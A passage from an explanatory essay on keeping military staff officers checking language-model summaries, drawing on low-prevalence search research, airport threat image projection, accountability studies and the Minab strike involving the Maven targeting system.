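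Readers could therefore become too trusting without having used a language model, because years of reports that people had written and checked would lead them to trust reports that people had sent without writing or checking. This may link the case to the view that reliability breeds complacency, although CNN's sources give no evidence of how the readers' habits developed. The organisational view also fits, because each reader may have assumed that someone earlier in the chain had checked the cargo, much as the units over Iraq relied on one another in 1994.

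The officer's summaries carry the same risk within a brigade. She knows that a model wrote them and that she did not open the engineers' report, but the planner sees a summary with her name on it from the responsible staff section. By the time the information reaches the commander as a line on a map, even someone who distrusts language models has no reason to think one was involved.

A later check stopped the operation against the ship, but it should have come before the aircraft took off. Confronting China is dangerous enough that the check would have been worth making even if only a tiny fraction of such reports were wrong. The published accounts do not explain why officials looked again when they did. If procedure required a review before any boarding, the system had a working safeguard, though a late one. If one person happened to become suspicious, the next false report might not be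 caught.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations of this incident and of a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated map data. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want inspectors general to have unrestricted access. With that access, investigators could check which sources the analyst opened after each earlier chatbot query. If the analyst had opened sources for weeks and then stopped after a run of correct answers, the case would closely resemble the officer's. If the analyst had never opened them, there was no habit of checking for experience with the chatbot to weaken.

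## What keeps checking up during months of service?

A brigade that can't rely on a course to keep its officers checking can still change their daily work. It could plant errors for them to find, have them write some summaries themselves, or hold them accountable for accuracy. It could also ask officers for their own judgement before they see the model's, or require checks only where a mistake would do serious harm. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but usually for less than a day and rarely with a language model.

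### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss rare errors even when they have no machine to trust. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial images that resembled X-rayed bags. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

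No computer had cleared the bags beforehand, so the misses did not come from trusting one. If the officer's model errs once in a hundred summaries, she would probably miss some of its errors even if she distrusted it. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports a logarithmic relationship between detection and target frequency, meaning that detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. People found very few of the rarest targets. A better model would therefore make fewer errors, but the officer would be more likely to miss each one.

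*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible causes of the effect. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less readily towards things that resemble it. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. A timer on the "approve" button or an on-screen list of unopened sources therefore probably won't help a brigade much.

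Short bursts of frequent targets have worked better. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and others, people searched images for guns and knives that rarely appeared. Partway through, the experimenters inserted a run of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told people after each one whether they were right. This reduced misses in the ordinary images, where weapons were still rare and people got no feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pools the research on feedback, explains that people judged from the burst how common weapons were and stayed more willing to report one afterwards.

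Becker and colleagues compared showing extra targets in one burst with scattering them through the work. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, and one in ten of the real displays contained a T. Fifty extra displays with feedback improved detection by similar amounts whether they were shown in a single run or spread out, and false alarms stayed rare. The low rate of false alarms is encouraging, because an officer who became more willing to report errors might also start querying sound summaries and waste the engineers' time.

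In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The extra displays helped them most with the letter that appeared more often in those displays. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more of the display. Seeded errors may therefore teach people what to look for without making them more careful in general. Officers who keep finding wrong weight limits could get better at noticing suspicious numbers but still overlook a missing minefield report.

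### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have used this idea for decades. Threat Image Projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real weapon. In an American version described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the conveyor belt stopped when a screener missed a projected threat, and a message directed the screener to search the bag.

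The best operational data come from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The average detection rate rose, eventually passing about 90 per cent, so the screeners did not get steadily worse at finding rare targets.

It is less clear that the projected threats kept screeners alert, because every screener saw them and there was no comparison group. Training, experience and better selection of staff could all have improved detection. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year.

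In covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on the projected threats also did better on these tests, so the scores helped identify good screeners. But screeners overall caught 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues suggest that some projected images are unrealistically easy, and cite an earlier finding that screeners at one airport thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

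Detection can also decline within a single shift. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which detection of projected threats began to fall after ten minutes under high workload. Seeded errors therefore do not remove the need for breaks. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every twenty minutes.

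Seeded errors are also not always better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, known cases planted among the real ones, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A brigade with a spare officer might do as well as it would with seeded errors by giving her half the checking, provided she has time for it. The partners in Skitka's experiment were busy and made no difference.

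### A scheme for a staff cell

Suppose ten officers share forty summaries a day, and the model gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Each officer handles four summaries a day, so she meets a real error about once every twenty-five working days. If the brigade seeds errors in another 4 per cent of summaries, she meets an error, real or seeded, about every five working days.

Over sixty working days the cell receives 96 seeded errors. If the officers catch 72 of them, their detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 84. In the same period the model makes about 24 errors of its own. If the officers catch those at the same rate, about six get through, though with so few errors the true number could easily be anywhere from two to ten by chance.

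In practice nobody would know that the model had made 24 errors, but the brigade can estimate the total from the share of seeded errors that the officers catch. If they catch three in four and report 18 real errors, the model probably made about 24.

All this assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to spot. The gap between projected threats and smuggled items at the airport is a reason to doubt it. If the officers catch 75 per cent of seeded errors but only 65 per cent of real ones, their eighteen finds imply that there were about twenty-eight real errors and that they missed about ten. The brigade should copy its seeded errors from mistakes the model has actually made, including omissions, rather than invent blunders anyone would notice.

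The scheme measures the cell much better than any one officer, because each officer meets only about ten seeded errors in sixty days. An officer who catches seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. Buser and colleagues found that they needed about a hundred projected threats per screener for a minimally reliable score, and more if the score had consequences for the screener. At this rate, an officer would need 625 working days, or about two and a half years, to meet a hundred seeded errors.

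Seeding could also harm calibration. An officer who catches an error every week may conclude that the model is wrong five times as often as it is, and waste time rechecking its work. Telling her which errors were seeded would correct this, but Becker and colleagues found that the benefit comes from targets seeming more common, so telling her might reduce it. False feedback, in which experimenters tell people they have missed targets that were never there, can also improve detection. But a brigade that tried this would be lying to its officers about their work, and officers who found out would have good reason to ignore its feedback.

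### When a seeded error gets out

An airport can safely add an image of a bomb to the scan of a bag because the bomb is only on the screen. Adding a wrong weight limit to a summary is more dangerous because someone could believe it and act on it. The officers miss 24 seeded errors during the cell's sixty days, and somebody has to remove each one before a planner sees it.

Over a working year of 250 days they would miss about a hundred seeded errors. If the removal procedure worked 99 per cent of the time, about one of these a year would still reach a real product. If seeding raised the detection of real errors from 50 to 75 per cent, it would stop about twenty-five more real errors a year. That looks like a good exchange unless the seeded error that escapes, which the brigade itself planted, is about a bridge.

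The software should therefore hold every seeded summary after the officer approves it, tell her at once what she missed, and restore the correct text before releasing it. The hold won't help if she has already phoned the planner with the wrong limit, so the cell should also keep seeded errors out of anything urgent.

Another risk of the feedback, Buser and colleagues warn, is that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. An officer who has just found this week's seeded error could relax in the same way. Seeding errors at random times helps, because finding one then gives her no reason to think the next summary is sound.

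### Giving the task back for a while

An officer who writes a summary herself has to read the reports behind it. Periodically returning the task to her should keep her in the habit of using the sources, and it interrupts the long run of mornings when she ignores them without consequence.

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a short return to manual monitoring helps, using the flight simulation that had produced the original complacency results. For the first forty minutes, participants were poor at noticing when the automated engine monitor missed a fault. Some then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, while a comparison group kept the automation throughout. In the remaining forty minutes, those who had monitored by hand caught significantly more of the automation's failures than before. It made little difference whether everyone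 in a group got the task back or only those who had been monitoring badly.

Tailoring the timing to each person may add little. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues switched a different task, tracking a target, between manual and automatic control for forty students. Half of the students triggered the switches through their own brain activity, and the other half received the same schedule regardless of their brain activity. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, including how well they detected automation failures. In a second experiment, participants who could turn on the automation themselves managed the simulated fuel less well and reported a heavier workload than those who received the same schedule without controlling it. The tracking task switched between manual and automatic control for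 everyone, so these results can't show whether returning a different task helps people monitor. But together with the 1996 finding, they suggest that a brigade could hand summaries back to officers on a fixed rota instead of waiting for signs that an officer's attention has slipped.

In the cell, handing back one summary in twenty would mean writing two a day by hand. If each takes forty minutes, that would take eighty minutes a day, shared among ten people. The officer could then compare her version with the model's, which would give her a rare chance to find a report the model had left out. Nobody knows whether the benefit would last for weeks. If the measure fails, it will most likely be because a busy section keeps postponing the manual summaries, or because officers ask the model for a draft and tidy it up.

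### Answering for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in an experiment with 181 participants. Those who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. In Skitka's training experiment, by contrast, explaining the two kinds of error had reduced only commission errors. A person who expects questions about accuracy has a reason to keep looking even when no announcement prompts her.

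It therefore matters what a person has to answer for. The officer already answers to her section chief, but for speed. If he picked one summary a day and asked her to show him the sentence in the source that supported it, this would take five minutes, and she could not answer from memory.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied accountability in their 1998 study of airline pilots, but it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. If so, a commander could not produce the same behaviour by announcing a new policy. Stressing accountability in the instructions for the process-control experiment also had little benefit.

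Accountability can also go wrong when it carries penalties. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or punish screeners according to their scores on projected threats, and that the system at the airport they studied could not supply data on false alarms. If false alarms aren't counted, a screener can raise her score by reporting anything doubtful. Similarly, an officer whose career depended on catching seeded errors might query every summary that contained a number, or trade tips with colleagues about which errors the brigade had planted.

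### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Many of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulation could probably have found the right one on their own. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is meant to get them to use that ability. A difference between the two answers is also a sign that something needs checking.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs in an experiment with 199 people, who made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. In one design, people decided first and could then revise their answer. In another they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in the third they had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a bad sign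 for a measure officers would have to use for months.

Forming a judgment before seeing the model's answer takes more work for some tasks than for others. Before asking the model which supply route is better, the officer can read two road reports and write down her choice in a few minutes. To judge a summary in advance, she would have to read everything it summarises, and then she would hardly need the model. A quicker method is to note the two or three facts that matter most that day, such as which bridges can carry tanks, look them up, and only then open the summary.

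After a hundred mornings of her note agreeing with the model, she might start writing whatever she expected the model to output. The brigade could detect this by looking at cases where the model was wrong. If her notes were wrong in the same way, either they were not independent of the model's output or the source itself was at fault.

### Checking by consequence

The earlier threshold for when a check is worth making implies that officers should concentrate their checks where an error would do the most harm. Checking all forty of the cell's summaries at ten minutes each takes 400 minutes a day. If four of the forty concern bridges, minefields or something equally serious, checking those four and a random tenth of the rest takes about 76 minutes. If a check catches four errors in five, the cell will still catch 80 per cent of errors in the serious summaries, but only 8 per cent of those in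 the rest. The random checks also provide a little evidence of how well the model is doing.

No experiment has tested this rule on a staff over months. An officer can justify it to herself on a busy morning, which was never true of the order to open every source. But someone must decide which summaries are serious, and they can't leave that to the model, because if it omits the only sentence about a bridge, the summary will look routine. The cell would have to sort the incoming reports rather than the summaries, perhaps by the unit that sent them, so that anything from the engineers always gets checked.

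Errors in the serious summaries would still be too rare. At an error rate of 1 per cent, each officer would meet a serious error about once in 250 working days, or once a year. The low-prevalence findings suggest that officers most need practice with seeded errors in these summaries, but a seeded error that went uncaught would also do the most damage there. The safest compromise is probably to seed serious errors only in summaries of past or exercise reports that have no live reader, and to accept that some officers will guess that these are tests.

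### When a machine checks as well

The US military has recently given some of the checking to software. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders make decisions, including about targeting. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed current and former officials said the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Analysts had noticed changes there in 2019 but had logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

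According to those officials, some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, some personnel were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think the software was supposed to perform.

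Palantir has since added such a check. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a source from the Bloomberg report, who said that new tools re-review the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, also relaying Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven and stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases.

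There is a good case for automating this check, because software can compare every target with recent images without the lapses that boredom causes in people. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. At Minab, commercial satellite images had shown a football pitch and painted walls since 2018.

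The danger is an omission error, in which people overlook whatever the software does not flag. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) counts this as part of automation bias. No published data show whether this has happened with Maven since the upgrade. But if some personnel expected the system to catch old intelligence when it could not, they have more reason to expect it now.

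Whether analysts with a tool are safer than analysts alone depends on how far human checking falls. Suppose analysts alone catch 75 per cent of errors, and a new tool independently catches half. Together they would miss 12.5 per cent. If the analysts relaxed and caught 50 per cent, the combined miss rate would return to 25 per cent, the same as before the tool was introduced. For errors that the tool can't detect, perhaps because every database it reads is out of date, the miss rate would double from 25 to 50 per cent.

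A brigade could limit this by having the software show what it compared and how old the evidence was, instead of a green tick. The brigade could also seed the kinds of errors the software is known to miss, and see whether its officers catch fewer of them after they start using the software.

### What has been tried with language models

Most of these measures are applied to language models by analogy with tasks such as baggage screening. Guns in suitcases and wrong numbers in paragraphs are both rare, but a gun has a familiar shape, while a wrong number may look normal until someone checks it against the source.

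| Measure | Who has tried it | With language-model users? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors to measure checking | Airport screeners; testers of Claude Code | Yes, within one session |
| Seeded errors to keep checking up | Students searching displays; airport screeners | No |
| Returning the task to people | Students in a flight simulation | No |
| Accountability for accuracy | Students; airline pilots | No |
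| Pay and feedback for correct answers | People solving puzzles with an AI assistant | Yes, over about seven puzzles |
| Judging before seeing the answer | People using a simulated AI on food decisions | No |
| Checks set by consequence | Nobody in a controlled test | No |
| Machine review of the evidence | US targeting staff using Maven | No published results |

The studies with language-model users give some support to feedback. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers and Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers generally did better after learning their results, though Shaw and Nave also paid participants for correct answers. However, the programmers seemed to lose the benefit of a visible failure after a single correct task. If officers behave the same way, one seeded error about every six working days may not be enough to keep them careful in between.

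Anthropic's test used only one dangerous command per person, so it could not show whether a regular supply would have kept the testers alert.

### What each view recommends

If reliability causes complacency, the brigade should start with seeded errors and manual summaries, because both interrupt the long run of correct output. It should continue them for as long as it uses the model, since checking would decline again if it stopped them.

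On the rational view, what officers check should depend on the consequences of an error, with a few random checks to keep their estimate of the error rate accurate. Seeded errors have a smaller role in this view. They are a good way to measure how many errors a check catches, but a brigade that uses them to make officers open sources for trivial summaries is adding checks that aren't worth making.

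Critics of the word "complacency" would look first at the roster, which allows twenty minutes for checks that take fifty. They would also want someone to settle whether the officer or the planner confirms load limits, and would be wary of using seeded errors to score each officer. They could also cite the Minab strike. NDTV reports that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site beforehand, that such a review was not mandatory, and that cuts had left only one such specialist at the command responsible. Asking the remaining staff to be more vigilant would not have replaced the missing reviewers.

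All three views support making checks easier. If the officer could open the engineers' report beside the sentence that cites it, without a second login, a check might take two minutes instead of ten. She would then gain less by skipping it, and her roster would leave time to check all five summaries. By the earlier arithmetic, the error rate above which a routine summary is worth checking would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent, so checking would be worthwhile even with a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.
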